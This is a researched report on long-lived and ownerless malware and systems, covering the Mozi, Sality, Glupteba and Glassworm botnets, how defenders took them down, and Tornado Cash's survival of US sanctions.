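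They found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. Nearly all the bots they found through the lists were also probing the internet for victims, so it is unlikely that many were other researchers' imitations. Mozi accounted for 81 percent of the addresses that tried this kind of attack on the Delft system.

Earlier researchers counted about 17,000 infected devices a day in 2022, before the kill switch. The counts come from different instruments, but if they are comparable, Mozi shrank by roughly nine tenths between its 2020 peak and 2022, and by only about a quarter between 2022 and 2025. ESET recorded a collapse in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 figure unless the botnet partly recovered or ESET was seeing an unrepresentative part of it.

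The way the kill switch worked may have helped some bots escape it. Bots normally pass a new configuration on to others, but a bot that installed the kill switch stopped communicating and couldn't pass it on. The sender would therefore have had to reach most of the bots directly, and any bot the sender missed could keep infecting devices.

Mozi persists through constant new infections, whereas Conficker can stay on the same neglected machine for years. Each new Mozi infection gets its own identifier, so Mohammed and colleagues could measure how long infections lasted. Half lasted less than about 10 hours, and the average was about two days. At that turnover, several thousand devices must catch Mozi every day to keep the total steady. Many are probably catching it again, since a restart may clear the malware but doesn't fix the flaw or change the weak password that let it in.

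Old equipment can also make the number of infections rise again. In September 2025, infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, although the malware had not changed. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that out-of-date devices had been added to the network.

A small number of long-lived bots keep the Mozi network connected. Each bot keeps a list of other bots and drops those that stop responding, so the longest-lived bots end up on many lists. In the Delft data, 83 bots, or 0.02 percent of the network, stayed active for the entire measurement period, and 71 percent of the other bots listed at least one of them. Removing these devices might damage Mozi more than cleaning thousands of short-lived infections.

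Nobody seems to be running the botnet now. Over ten months, the researchers saw the same five versions of the malware and no new orders. The two most common configurations still set bots to report to a statistics page that appeared to be offline. However, the newest flaw that Mozi exploits entered the public catalogue of software flaws in 2022, after Mozi's creators were arrested. Either somebody updated Mozi after the arrests, or it was using the flaw before anyone catalogued it.

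### New owners for old malware

The missing signature check in PlugX allowed the police to clean infected computers, but a criminal could have exploited it just as easily. Aimé and Meslay say that their $7 method has worked on other addresses too. They know of three more addresses that related versions of the worm report to, but could not find out what had happened to them. One seemed to be running a program that imitates internet services for malware analysis, so another researcher may already control it.

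Spies have already taken over abandoned malware in this way. Andromeda was a common criminal tool in the 2010s. Police arrested the botnet's alleged head, a Belarusian, in 2017, but the malware survived. Computer Weekly reports that it turned up in 2021 on refurbished laptops that a British government scheme was giving to vulnerable children.

In December 2021 somebody plugged a USB stick into a computer in Ukraine. According to CyberScoop, it carried a 2013 version of Andromeda, which began contacting domains that its original operators had let expire. The security company Mandiant found that a new owner had registered at least three such domains. The new owner profiled the infected machines, then sent spying tools to selected victims in an operation that MITRE ATT&CK's *C0026* (2023) dates to August and September 2022. Mandiant suspects that the new owner was Turla, a Russian espionage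 group. This is probable but not certain, since the attribution rests largely on similarities to the group's earlier tools and tactics.

Outsiders can repurpose a botnet while its original operators still control it. Russian military intelligence did this with Moobot, a botnet of infected devices run by criminals, according to the US Department of Justice. Censys' *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (2026) identifies the likely mechanism as a dormant function in Moobot's code that downloads and runs other programs.

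Mozi's signature check prevents this kind of takeover, but it also means that defenders cannot order the bots to stop without the private keys. They can still clean devices, block Mozi's traffic or try to corrupt the lists that the bots use to find one another. Whoever sent the kill switch in 2023 had the private keys. If they still have them, they could order the remaining bots to shut down or put them back to work.

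## Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that ran for 23 years

Sality was a botnet of Windows computers. Like Mozi's bots, its bots accepted only signed orders but found one another through lists that outsiders could tamper with. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the security company tampered with Sality's lists on 31 August 2026 and cut more than 15,000 infected machines off from their operator.

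Unlike Conficker, Sality still had an owner, who sent new programs to the bots until the end. Running the botnet took little work, though, because the malware spread by itself and the bots passed orders to each other without a server.

### Why it lasted

*Sality* (Falliere, 2011) dates the malware's first public sighting to June 2003. Early versions recorded what people typed, collected stored passwords and emailed them to the attacker through Russian mail servers. The malware's name comes from "Salavat-city", the heading of some of these emails, which refers to a town in the Russian region of Bashkortostan. CrowdStrike still thinks the operator works from there.

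Sality adopted a peer-to-peer design in 2008. *Sality* (Kleissner, 2015) reports that two early test networks died out, a third network started in 2009, and a fourth started in 2010. CrowdStrike calls the last two version 3 and version 4. They had the same operator but used incompatible protocols and different keys, and they ran side by side until 2026.

According to CrowdStrike, Sality lasted so long because it had no central server for the police to seize and because it was a file infector, a type of malware that attaches its code to program files already on the computer. Anyone who runs an infected program also runs Sality, and anyone who copies the program to a USB drive or a shared folder copies the infection too. New infections therefore kept appearing without spam campaigns or any other work by the operator.

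Sality also defended itself on each machine by shutting down security programs, turning off Windows' security warnings and blocking network traffic that mentioned certain antivirus companies. Even so, Kleissner thought almost any antivirus product would catch it, and that switching on Windows updates was enough to remove it, because Microsoft's removal tool recognised it. Infections were concentrated in countries such as India, Egypt, Vietnam and Pakistan, which Kleissner blamed on pirated copies of Windows with updates disabled, much as the Conficker researchers did for that worm.

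The operator sometimes helped the botnet spread. An earlier CrowdStrike profile reports that it grew significantly from the summer of 2017, when it began to exploit EternalBlue, the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used that May.

### From a million machines to 15,000

Published figures for Sality's size range from 15,000 to 11 million because they measure different things. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) cites Europol's figures of up to one million infected machines at the peak and more than 11 million unique IP addresses linked to the botnet to date. The second figure is a running total, like Sekoia's 2.5 million for PlugX. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports this as 11 million infected devices, which is almost certainly too many. CrowdStrike's 15,000 is the number of machines still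 connected at the end.

Around the middle of Sality's life, Kleissner measured the botnet with a crawler, a program that joined the network and repeatedly requested other bots' addresses. It found 507,692 bots in July 2014 and 320,652 in September 2015. Kleissner's team had also taken over some of the expired web addresses that Sality had used to download programs. With data from those included, the team saw up to two million IP addresses a day, and Kleissner estimated that about four million machines were infected worldwide.

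That estimate is hard to reconcile with Europol's peak of one million. The difference may be partly because many computers contacting the expired addresses had lost touch with the peer-to-peer network, leaving them infected but unable to receive anything new from the operator. By contrast, crawling can underestimate a botnet's size by a factor of about 100, according to *SoK*, a 2013 study of peer-to-peer botnets by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues.

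If the 2015 crawl and the 2026 count are roughly comparable, Sality lost about 95 percent of its machines in 11 years, an average decline of 24 percent a year. Conficker declined at close to that rate in the countries where it declined most slowly. So the file infector slowed Sality's decline but didn't prevent it, even with an operator at work. CrowdStrike took down what was left of a much larger network.

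### What the operator did and earned

Sality's only function was to download and run other programs. To give the bots new programs, the operator wrote a short list of web addresses, signed it with the private key and released it into the network. Each bot regularly checked its neighbours for a newer list, then downloaded the files at those addresses. By late 2015, Kleissner had counted 241 lists on the larger network, about one every ten days, and 96 on the smaller one, about one every three weeks.

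Over the years the downloaded programs sent spam, stole passwords and let other people route their traffic through the infected machines. For the last eight years the main one was EggJagger, which steals cryptocurrency. People normally copy and paste cryptocurrency addresses because they are long strings of characters. When a victim copies one, EggJagger replaces it with one of the operator's addresses, and the money goes to the operator unless the victim notices the change before paying.

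CrowdStrike estimates that the operator stole at least 12.1 million rubles (about $150,000) this way, or some $19,000 a year over eight years. It reports that the "never-spent portfolio value" peaked at about 147 million rubles, nominally $1.35 million, in January 2025. It isn't clear from that phrase whether the operator kept all the coins or whether this is what they would have been worth unspent. Either way, most of the larger figure reflects the rise in cryptocurrency prices. CrowdStrike judges that the proceeds were enough to support one criminal with few overheads.

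The estimate covers only EggJagger, so it leaves out any income from spam and other services, including everything the operator earned in the first 15 years or so. CrowdStrike also doesn't subtract the operator's costs, which were probably small because the victims paid for the computers and electricity, and many of the download addresses were on websites the operator had hacked. The botnet could keep running without the stolen money, but the income gave one person a reason to go on issuing lists.

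The operator occasionally had other motives. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operator sent the bots a program that directed a flood of traffic at a Ukrainian web forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv as it happened. In September 2023, another program targeted a Russian cryptocurrency exchange. The operator had compiled it only seconds before uploading it, and CrowdStrike suspects the motive was a personal quarrel, perhaps over a transaction.

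### How CrowdStrike isolated the bots

Most infected computers sat behind a firewall or router that blocked incoming connections, so they could only make outgoing ones. They depended on a small number of infected machines that did accept incoming connections, known as super peers. Kleissner's 2015 crawl found only 217 super peers among more than 320,000 bots.

Each bot stored a limited list of super peers and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. In its own list, the bot raised the reputation of super peers that responded, lowered the reputation of those that didn't, and deleted a super peer after enough failures.

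CrowdStrike interfered with these checks so that bots removed real super peers from their lists. It then filled the empty places with the addresses of its own sinkholes. It targeted the super peers first because orders travelled through them. CrowdStrike describes the interference only as protocol-level manipulation and has not published the exact messages.

CrowdStrike couldn't contact the machines behind firewalls, so it waited for them to contact a sinkhole during their routine checks. When one did, the sinkhole's replies emptied that machine's peer list too, leaving it no way to reach the operator's lists of downloads.

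But the bots still held the last lists they had received, and the operator could have placed a new program at one of those addresses, so the police acted against the addresses at the same time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that US agencies seized domains in the United States while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania dealt with others hosted in Europe. These actions probably kept out strangers too. Kleissner had found in 2015 that the downloaded files carried no signature, so anyone who took over an expired address could have run a program on the bots that visited it.

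None of this required the private key. Without it, CrowdStrike could not shut the bots down with a signed command, as someone had done with Mozi, but it could block anyone else's orders. Europol had been helping police forces find and remove parts of Sality's infrastructure since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the final weeks of preparation. The CrowdStrike researcher Tillmann Werner called the operation "the most complex botnet takeover we have ever done", according to The Next Web's *CrowdStrike and the FBI are dismantling Sality after 23 years* (2026).

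### Flaws that the operator could not repair

The operation worked because Sality's bots did not verify one another. Any machine, infected or not, could become a peer if it was publicly reachable and gave the right responses.

Rossow and colleagues argue that peer-to-peer botnets can hardly avoid this. Bots can easily authenticate orders because they all come from one person with one key, but their peers are unfamiliar machines that constantly join and leave. To tell real peers from impostors, the bots would need a central authority to vouch for them, and the peer-to-peer design is meant to avoid having one.

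Researchers had known for years that the network was open. A Symantec researcher once wrote a client that joined it to estimate its size. In 2013 Rossow, Werner and colleagues tested ways of disrupting all the peer-to-peer botnets then active. They found that Sality's reputation scheme made attacks on it significantly harder, because a newly inserted peer starts with no record of having responded. Werner's company used the weakness to take the botnet down thirteen years later.

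The operator could not close the gap in the meantime, because Sality's code sits inside many infected program files. CrowdStrike points out that a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, splitting the botnet instead of upgrading it.

Rossow and colleagues report that version 4 fixed a critical vulnerability in the way version 3 downloaded files. But the fix did not spread to machines running version 3, which stayed on their own network. In July 2014 that network had 415,696 bots, compared with 91,996 on the version 4 network, and it was still running in 2026.

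An update may not have been impossible. The operator could run any program on a connected bot, and that program could perhaps have replaced the malware in memory. But the old code would have remained in infected files on the computer, on USB drives and in shared folders, and could have started again from there. The file infector that kept renewing the botnet therefore also preserved its flaws. A defender who finds a flaw in software that cannot be updated can spend years working out how to use it.

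### The same method against GameOver Zeus and Kelihos

Defenders had previously corrupted the peer lists of botnets that their operators could update. GameOver Zeus, which appeared in 2011, stole banking passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware* cites estimates of 500,000 to one million infected computers and more than $100 million in losses.

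GameOver Zeus bots exchanged software updates as well as orders and peer lists. They automatically blocked sinkholes that contacted them too aggressively, and a bot that lost all its peers could fall back on a changing list of domain names, as Conficker did. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains that defenders therefore had to simultaneously spread their own peer list through the network, take control of the fallback domains, and knock the operator's servers offline at the end of May 2014 so that he could not regain control in the first few hours. CrowdStrike describes no comparable fallback in Sality.

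The attack worked, at least at first. That July, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all the active bots were communicating only with the court-approved substitute server. Internet providers and victims had reduced the number of infected computers by 31 percent, so more than two thirds were still infected. U.S. prosecutors had charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with helping to run the botnet.

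Kelihos, which mostly sent spam, came back repeatedly. Its bots added any peer list they received from another bot to their own, up to 500 entries at a time, so false entries spread easily. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* counts four successful takeovers that used false entries. After each of the first three, the operator, Peter Levashov, bought new infections and rebuilt the botnet from scratch. Krebs on Security relayed reports that one new version was out within hours of a takedown.

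The malware's author also kept adding defences. Later versions encrypted their messages in several layers and carried a blacklist of suspicious addresses, which had 1,403 entries by March 2017. But the bots still merged other bots' lists, and the fourth takeover used the same weakness in April 2017. This time Spanish police also arrested Levashov, and the last generation of about 40,000 machines had no successor. One case can't prove that the arrest prevented a successor, but the three earlier takeovers had failed while he was free and willing to pay for new machines.

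### After the takedown

Sality's operator is still free. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that the authorities announced no arrests and have not publicly identified anyone. Kapko reports that CrowdStrike considers the botnet irrecoverable. That may be right for the machines behind firewalls, which nobody can contact from outside, but it is less certain for the super peers. They still accept any peer that responds correctly, so in principle the operator could try to get back onto their lists using CrowdStrike's method. The operator presumably still has the private keys, and a bot would accept a newly signed list if it received one.

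The operation left Sality on every infected computer. Beardslee (2026) points out in *Sality's Peer List, Turned Against It* that it can go on infecting files. Programs it downloaded earlier also remain active. EggJagger needs no further orders to replace a copied address, so existing copies could still be sending victims' payments to an operator who has lost contact with them. The Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers and national response teams to find the infected machines and warn their owners.

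For now, the malware on these machines fits the definition of ownerless software, because CrowdStrike can isolate the machines but not command them, and the operator has no working way to reach them. No reports of a revival seem to have appeared, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because nearly all the coverage dates from the first days of September 2026 and a replacement botnet might not carry the Sality name.

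## Glupteba and Glassworm, botnets that take orders from a blockchain

Sality's operator lost the botnet because outsiders could rewrite the address lists its bots relied on. The operators of Glupteba and Glassworm published their servers' addresses in public blockchain transactions, which nobody can rewrite. Defenders still disrupted both botnets, although iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* cites earlier reports that using a blockchain made Glassworm's infrastructure impossible to kill. Glupteba came back about six months later, and malware that closely resembles Glassworm appeared within two weeks of its takedown.

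### Why put a server's address on a blockchain

The address that bots contact is usually a botnet's weak point, and defenders took over the ones that PlugX and Conficker used.

A Bitcoin transaction can carry up to 80 bytes of arbitrary data, and a transaction on Solana, another blockchain, can carry a short note called a memo. The botnet's operator builds a blockchain wallet's address into the malware, then posts a transaction from that wallet containing the current server's name. Each bot looks up the wallet's latest transaction, reads the name and connects to that server. If police seize the server, the operator rents another and posts its name, and the bots switch to it the next time they look.

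*A Deep Dive into Glupteba Internals*, by Nozomi Networks, a security company that has tracked the botnet for years, explains the appeal of announcing domains on a blockchain. Nobody can censor the transactions, anyone can read them, and only the holder of the wallet's private key can announce a new domain. Defenders can't register the next domain in advance because the operator may not have chosen it yet. The method is also cheap. Nozomi Networks found leftover balances of between $28 and $77 in three of Glupteba's early wallets.

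Bots can't always read the record, though, because they don't keep their own copy of the blockchain and rely on somebody else's computer to look up the transaction. Glupteba's bots usually did this through public websites such as blockchain.com and blockstream.info.

### Glupteba's Bitcoin backup

Glupteba infects Windows computers, often when people download what they think is pirated software. It steals passwords, mines cryptocurrency and routes other people's traffic through the infected machines. According to Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation*, the bots normally took orders from ordinary web servers. If those didn't respond, a bot fetched the latest transaction from a Bitcoin wallet and used a key stored in the malware to decrypt the backup domain name it contained.

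In early December 2021 Google worked with Cloudflare and other internet companies to take down Glupteba's servers and put warning pages in front of its domains. Over the previous year Google had removed about 63 million Google Docs that were distributing the malware. On 7 December it announced a lawsuit against two people, believed to be in Russia, for running the botnet. But Google could not remove the Bitcoin backup, and it warned that the operators would probably use it. The Record's *Google disrupts Glupteba botnet, files lawsuit against two Russians* (2021) noted that the gang could still control all the infected machines through the backup.

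The operators reacted at once. Nozomi Networks reconstructed their moves by searching the entire Bitcoin blockchain for transactions that Glupteba's keys could decrypt. The operators registered three new domains on 6 December and posted one a day from 7 to 9 December. A few days later they began posting the addresses of servers on Tor, a network that hides where a server is. They last posted that year on 29 December, and the wallets were then inactive for five months.

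Posting resumed around the start of June 2022 from 17 wallets, up from four in the 2021 campaign. The number of Tor addresses had risen tenfold. Nozomi concluded that Glupteba was back on a much larger scale and that Google's action had most likely not damaged it severely.

Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet*, from November 2022, by contrast reports 78 percent fewer infected machines than a year earlier, although it acknowledges that the operators had resumed some activity. Both accounts can be right. Nozomi counted wallets and server addresses, which an operator can multiply for a few dollars and has good reason to keep in reserve after losing a set of servers. Google's figure is closer to a measure of the botnet's size, but Google was judging its own work and did not say how it counted.

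The 2022 wallets were also new. A machine infected in 2021 had the old wallets' addresses built in, so it would not have read the new posts unless the operators had updated it before they went quiet. Nozomi describes the 2022 campaign as built from scratch. The Bitcoin record therefore probably helped the operators keep control of their old machines for a few weeks, but the revival depended on the operators being free to infect new ones.

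The lawsuit did not change that. The court entered a default judgment against the two defendants, who were in Russia and out of its reach, and ordered them and their American lawyer to pay Google's legal fees for trying to mislead it. Shortly before the ruling, the operators registered 17 domains in one day and posted 16 of them to the blockchain within two days.

The Hacker News' *Glupteba Botnet Continues to Thrive Despite Google's Attempts to Disrupt It* (December 2022) described the campaign as ongoing. Google's and Nozomi's figures stop in 2022, so they don't show how much of Glupteba is left today.

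### Glassworm's four channels

Glassworm's operators targeted software developers, whose passwords give access to code that many other people run. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) dates the campaign to at least early 2025. The operators hid the malware in extensions for code editors and in packages of reusable code. They then used passwords stolen from infected developers to plant it in more than 300 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.

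The malware had four command channels:

| Channel | What the bots found there | What defenders did to it |
|---|---|---|
| Solana blockchain | Memos containing server addresses | "Takeover" of several wallets, not explained |
| BitTorrent's peer-to-peer network | Configuration data, stored under public keys built into the malware | Apparently an eclipse attack |
| Google Calendar | Event titles containing encoded server paths | No details published, though Google took part |
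| Rented servers | The programs to download and run | No details published |

(In an eclipse attack, defenders surround part of a peer-to-peer network with their own machines, so that requests for a piece of data reach only them.)

CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation acted against all four channels at once, at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026, because the operators could have used any channel left open to direct the bots to new servers. CrowdStrike and its partners had taken the same approach against GameOver Zeus in 2014, but Google's action against Glupteba had left one channel open.

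### What happened to the Solana wallets

CrowdStrike could not have deleted the old memos. iTnews reports that the company spoke of a "takeover" of multiple Solana wallets. iTnews asked what this involved, including whether CrowdStrike had captured the private keys, but apparently got no answer.

One clue is that CrowdStrike says all infected machines now contact a harmless address it runs. If CrowdStrike had the keys, it could have posted a newer memo naming that address, and the bots would have followed it. That would fit the word "takeover", but it would not be final, because the operators would still have the keys and could post an even newer memo.

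CrowdStrike might also have redirected the bots without the keys. Anyone can send a transaction to somebody else's wallet, and it will appear in that wallet's history. If Glassworm's bots read memos from the history without checking who had signed them, a stranger could have redirected the bots by sending a memo. Or CrowdStrike may have posted nothing on Solana and redirected the bots through the servers that the memos named. Any memo posted on or after 26 May would be publicly visible in the wallets' history, so outsiders could use the history to narrow down the possibilities.

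### New extensions, new wallet

On 9 and 10 June, two weeks after the takedown, somebody uploaded two malicious extensions to Open VSX, a public collection of add-ons for code editors. *GlassWASM* (Edwards, 2026), written for the security company Socket, describes them. Each was a copy of a genuine but long-neglected extension, with the same name and version number and a hidden program added. The program looked up a Solana wallet and read the memo "[9] dodod.lat". The number gives the length of the domain name that follows, a format that Glassworm also used. The program then downloaded a script from that domain and ran it.

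Edwards links the extensions to Glassworm's developer with medium confidence. The method and memo format match, but a competent imitator could have copied both from published reports, and the wallet, domain and programming language were all new. When Edwards tested the server two days after the upload, it delivered nothing, so nobody could tell what the attack was for. Open VSX quickly removed both extensions.

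The wallet's earliest memo with this domain dates from 23 May, three days before CrowdStrike's takedown, and another followed on 4 June. If the wallet belonged to Glassworm's operators, they already had a spare channel that CrowdStrike either missed or couldn't yet connect to them.

In *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, Boychenko (2026) reported two more malicious extensions in October, with thousands of installs between them, from a group that Socket links to Glassworm. Install counts can mislead, however. Mikaël Barbero, Open VSX's head of security, warned that Glassworm's attackers had used automated downloads to make earlier extensions look popular (relayed in Security Point Break's *GlassWorm is Back as GlassWASM, Hiding in Open VSX Extensions*, 2026).

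None of these accounts indicates that the operators recovered the machines they lost in May. The June extensions had a new wallet built in, which the old bots were presumably not programmed to check. If this is Glassworm's return, it resembles Glupteba's in that the same people are probably starting again with new victims.

### How much protection the record gives

A blockchain record protects only part of the connection between operator and bot. The bot also has to reach a service that reads the blockchain, and the transaction has to name a working server, so defenders can attack the connection at either point. Anyone who seizes the domain named in the latest transaction will receive the bots' connections until the operator posts a new transaction. Nozomi Networks states that without the wallet's private key, "taking over the botnet is not possible", but this is true only of the wallet.

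Blocking the lookup services is practical only on some networks. Nozomi advises companies to block blockchain websites, which causes little disruption in a factory or a hospital. Edwards advises against blocking Solana's main public service outright, because many legitimate programs use it, and suggests looking for programs that read a blockchain when they have no reason to.

The permanent record also helps investigators, who can see each new address as soon as the bots can and can still consult the old ones as evidence. In March 2026 three security companies published separate reports on malicious code aimed at developers. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks such code, found the same Solana wallet in several of these attacks and concluded that they were all Glassworm. The operators kept rewriting the malware to escape detection, but Koi Security found that it still fetched its server's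 address from Solana, which helped researchers recognise it.

Defenders can cut off the existing bots if they disrupt every channel together, and CrowdStrike says it has done so. The claim that such botnets can't be taken down is therefore wrong as it stands. But defenders can't stop an operator who still has the wallet's key from posting new orders. If any bots still read that wallet and trust what they find, the operator could regain control of them with one cheap transaction.

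An operator could post the orders themselves on the blockchain instead of a server's address, which would leave no server to seize. Eighty bytes is enough to name a website to attack but too little for a new program, and the operator would still need somewhere to send stolen passwords.

### If the operator disappeared

Neither botnet is known to have lost its operator, but the design makes it fairly clear what would happen. The last transaction would stay on the blockchain for as long as the network ran, and the bots would keep reading it. But once nobody paid the bills, the hosting company would shut down the server listed in that transaction and the domain registration would expire, often within a year or so. The bots would then keep looking up a dead address, and nobody could replace it without the private key.

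Somebody else could register the expired domain, as the suspected Russian spies did with Andromeda's. The bots would keep reading the same name from the permanent record, since the absent operator would never replace it. In the extensions that Edwards examined, the malware executes whatever script the domain returns, so the new owner could run any program on the infected machines. Defenders could also register the domain and use it as a sinkhole.

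Some of Glupteba's transactions contained Tor addresses instead. A Tor address is derived from the server's private key, so it can't expire and pass to a new owner. If that key disappeared along with the operator, bots that relied on the address would stay infected, but nobody could send them orders through it.

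## Tornado Cash, a contract that sanctions could not switch off

Glupteba and Glassworm stored only a server's address on a blockchain, so defenders could still target the server. Tornado Cash, a service that hides who is paying whom on Ethereum, keeps its core program on the blockchain itself. Its authors gave up control of that program in 2020. The US government put it on a sanctions list in August 2022 and took it off in March 2025, and it kept working throughout. In December 2026 it held about $444 million in ether, and researchers warned that part of its cryptography was no longer safe.

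### How the pools work

Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who knows your address can see everything you receive and spend. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) lists ordinary reasons to want more privacy, such as commercial confidentiality and protection from surveillance. Thieves want it too, because without it investigators can follow stolen coins from address to address.

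Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many people's money so that outsiders can't tell whose is whose. Each pool accepts deposits of one fixed size, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, because an unusual sum would reveal its owner when it was withdrawn.

To make a deposit, the user's software picks two random numbers, which together form the deposit note. It then computes a hash of the note, which nobody can feasibly turn back into the original numbers. The user sends the hash and the money to the pool's contract, which adds the hash to a public list.

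When a user withdraws, their software creates a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that the user knows the note behind one of the listed fingerprints without revealing which one. The user also publishes a second fingerprint, made from only one of the note's two numbers. The contract pays out if the proof is valid and the second fingerprint has not appeared before. It then records that fingerprint so nobody can use the same note twice.

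A Tornado Cash pool provides more privacy as more people deposit into it. A lone depositor has none, but if 1,000 people have each put in 1 ether, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who made a given withdrawal.

A withdrawal costs a fee, and a new address has no ether to pay it. If the user sends ether from an old address, the payment links the two addresses. Tornado Cash therefore has relayers, who submit the withdrawal, pay the fee and keep a small part of the money.

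### What the authors gave up

The first version of Tornado Cash gave its developers an operator key, which let them replace the verifier (the separate contract that checks the proofs) or transfer the operator role to another address.

The developers needed the operator's power for a while because the proof system was unfinished. It depends on public values computed from secret random numbers, and anyone who knows those secrets can forge proofs. In May 2020, more than a thousand volunteers took turns adding their own secrets. The resulting values are safe if at least one volunteer destroyed their secret. The developers installed these values and then transferred the operator's role to an address for which nobody has a key.

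Until then, the developers could have installed a verifier that accepted false proofs and taken all the money, and so could a thief who stole their key or police who seized it. Giving up the role protected depositors from all of them, but it removed the only way to replace the verifier if it failed. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Swiss National Bank and a private company, notes that since 2020 nobody could have altered the contracts without changing Ethereum itself.

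Some parts of the project stayed under human control. In February 2021 it distributed 500,000 TORN tokens to early users, and holders can vote on changes. In May 2023 an attacker gained full control of this voting system. The token's price dropped 40 percent, then recovered after the attacker gave up control and kept a relatively small number of tokens. Token holders have no control over the core pools, so the attacker could not have emptied them.

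### The layers around the contract

A deposit or withdrawal normally passes through several businesses and volunteers on its way to the contract, and a government can pressure most of them.

| Layer | What it does | What a government can do | What happened after August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Prepares deposits and withdrawals | Have it taken down | The main sites went offline, but the code is public and anyone can host a copy |
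| Relayers | Submit withdrawals for new addresses | Sanction or prosecute those it can identify | The US sanctions covered the relayer service |
| Exchanges | Swap ordinary money for cryptocurrency | Fine them or revoke their licences | Some blocked transactions involving Tornado Cash |
| Network access providers | Connect wallets to Ethereum | Order them to block certain addresses | Providers blocked access |
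| Block builders | Choose which transactions go into a block | Penalise those within its jurisdiction | Some large builders began excluding Tornado Cash in 2023 |
| Proposers | Choose which block to add to the chain | Penalise those within its jurisdiction | Some accepted only blocks without Tornado Cash |
| Nodes | Check and store the blocks | Little, with about 7,500 of them to police | No sign that they rejected blocks |
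| Core contracts | Hold the money and check proofs | Nothing directly | They kept running |

A skilled user can avoid the first four layers by running a copy of the website and a node at home and withdrawing to an address that already has some ether. Every user still depends on the proposers, because a transaction takes effect only when one of them adds it to the chain. Most people lack these skills, so losing the website may be enough to stop them from using Tornado Cash.

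### What the sanctions did to use

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Hackers had stolen $625 million from the Ronin Bridge that March and sent hundreds of millions of dollars of it through Tornado Cash. The sanctions barred Americans, and anyone in the United States, from dealing with the listed addresses. Most foreigners could still use them legally, so full compliance would not have ended their use.

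The $7 billion probably includes a lot of legitimate money. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study cited by Wu and Bear estimated that about 70 percent of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit. If the $7 billion were only the illicit 30 percent, the total would have been over $23 billion, about three times what the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis counted flowing into the mixer.

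Chainalysis found that inflows dropped by 68 percent in the first 30 days after the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues counted deposits and withdrawals in the ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Fewer new addresses also used the pools. They found no sign that anyone had anticipated the sanctions, since the price of TORN peaked the day before the announcement and then fell by about 60 percent within days.

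Wu and Bear report a much steeper fall of 97 percent in daily transactions on the original version of Tornado Cash. They describe this as the immediate impact, whereas the Fed study's weekly averages probably include some of the later recovery. Daily transactions across all of Ethereum's privacy services fell by 48 percent, so people also avoided mixers that had not been sanctioned.

### How use can fall while the balance recovers

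The Fed study also found that, after a rush of withdrawals, pool balances climbed through 2023, in some pools to near or above their earlier peaks. Wu and Bear likewise found persistent net inflows in the years after the sanctions.

These findings are compatible because a pool's balance grows by deposits minus withdrawals, while its use is the sum of the two. A pool with 100 deposits and 99 withdrawals a week handles 199 transactions and grows by one deposit. If activity falls to 20 deposits and 15 withdrawals, use drops 82 percent, but the pool grows by five deposits a week.

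The recovery looks weaker on closer inspection. The study's averages imply 34 more withdrawals than deposits a week after the sanctions, so later inflows had to make up for a large initial outflow. The study also compares average balances before and after the announcement, but the earlier period starts in January 2020, when the pools were new and nearly empty, which makes the later average look better. Even so, the average balance of the 100-ether pool, which holds most of the money, was lower after the sanctions than before.

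A growing balance doesn't prove that the mixer is working well. Brownworth and colleagues use the number of deposits waiting in a pool as a measure of anonymity, but a thousand deposits from one person don't hide that person among other users. Deposits whose owners have lost their notes also stay in the balance forever. The study concludes that the mixer still functioned but gave less privacy than before, because fewer people were using it.

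According to Wu and Bear, exchanges funded about 14 percent of Tornado Cash depositors before the sanctions and under 3 percent afterwards, while the share funded from addresses with no known owner rose from 76 to 95 percent. They conclude that law-abiding users left and that those who stayed were harder to trace. This is plausible, but some of those who stayed may have been law-abiding exchange customers who moved their money through a private wallet first because exchanges had begun blocking Tornado Cash.

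Many criminals kept using Tornado Cash. The 2025 study *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions*, which Wu and Bear cite, found that attackers used it in 78 percent of Ethereum security incidents through mid-2025. Wu and Bear also report that the most sophisticated criminals had largely given up mixers by then. Both findings can be true if the criminals who gave up mixers were few but handled large sums.

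Many legitimate users seem to have switched to Railgun, a rival that checks deposits against lists of suspicious addresses. Railgun's share of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network grew from 13 percent in 2022 to about 70 percent in 2025. The sanctions never stopped the Tornado Cash contract, but they took away most of its market, which did not quickly return after they ended in March 2025. Tornado Cash had 25 percent of mixer transactions that year.

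### Why a few willing builders are enough

Builders assemble most Ethereum blocks and offer them to the proposer whose turn it is. The proposer usually takes the block that pays the most. Twelve builders produced about 79 percent of the blocks in the Fed study's sample. If they had all refused Tornado Cash transactions, using the mixer would have become much harder.

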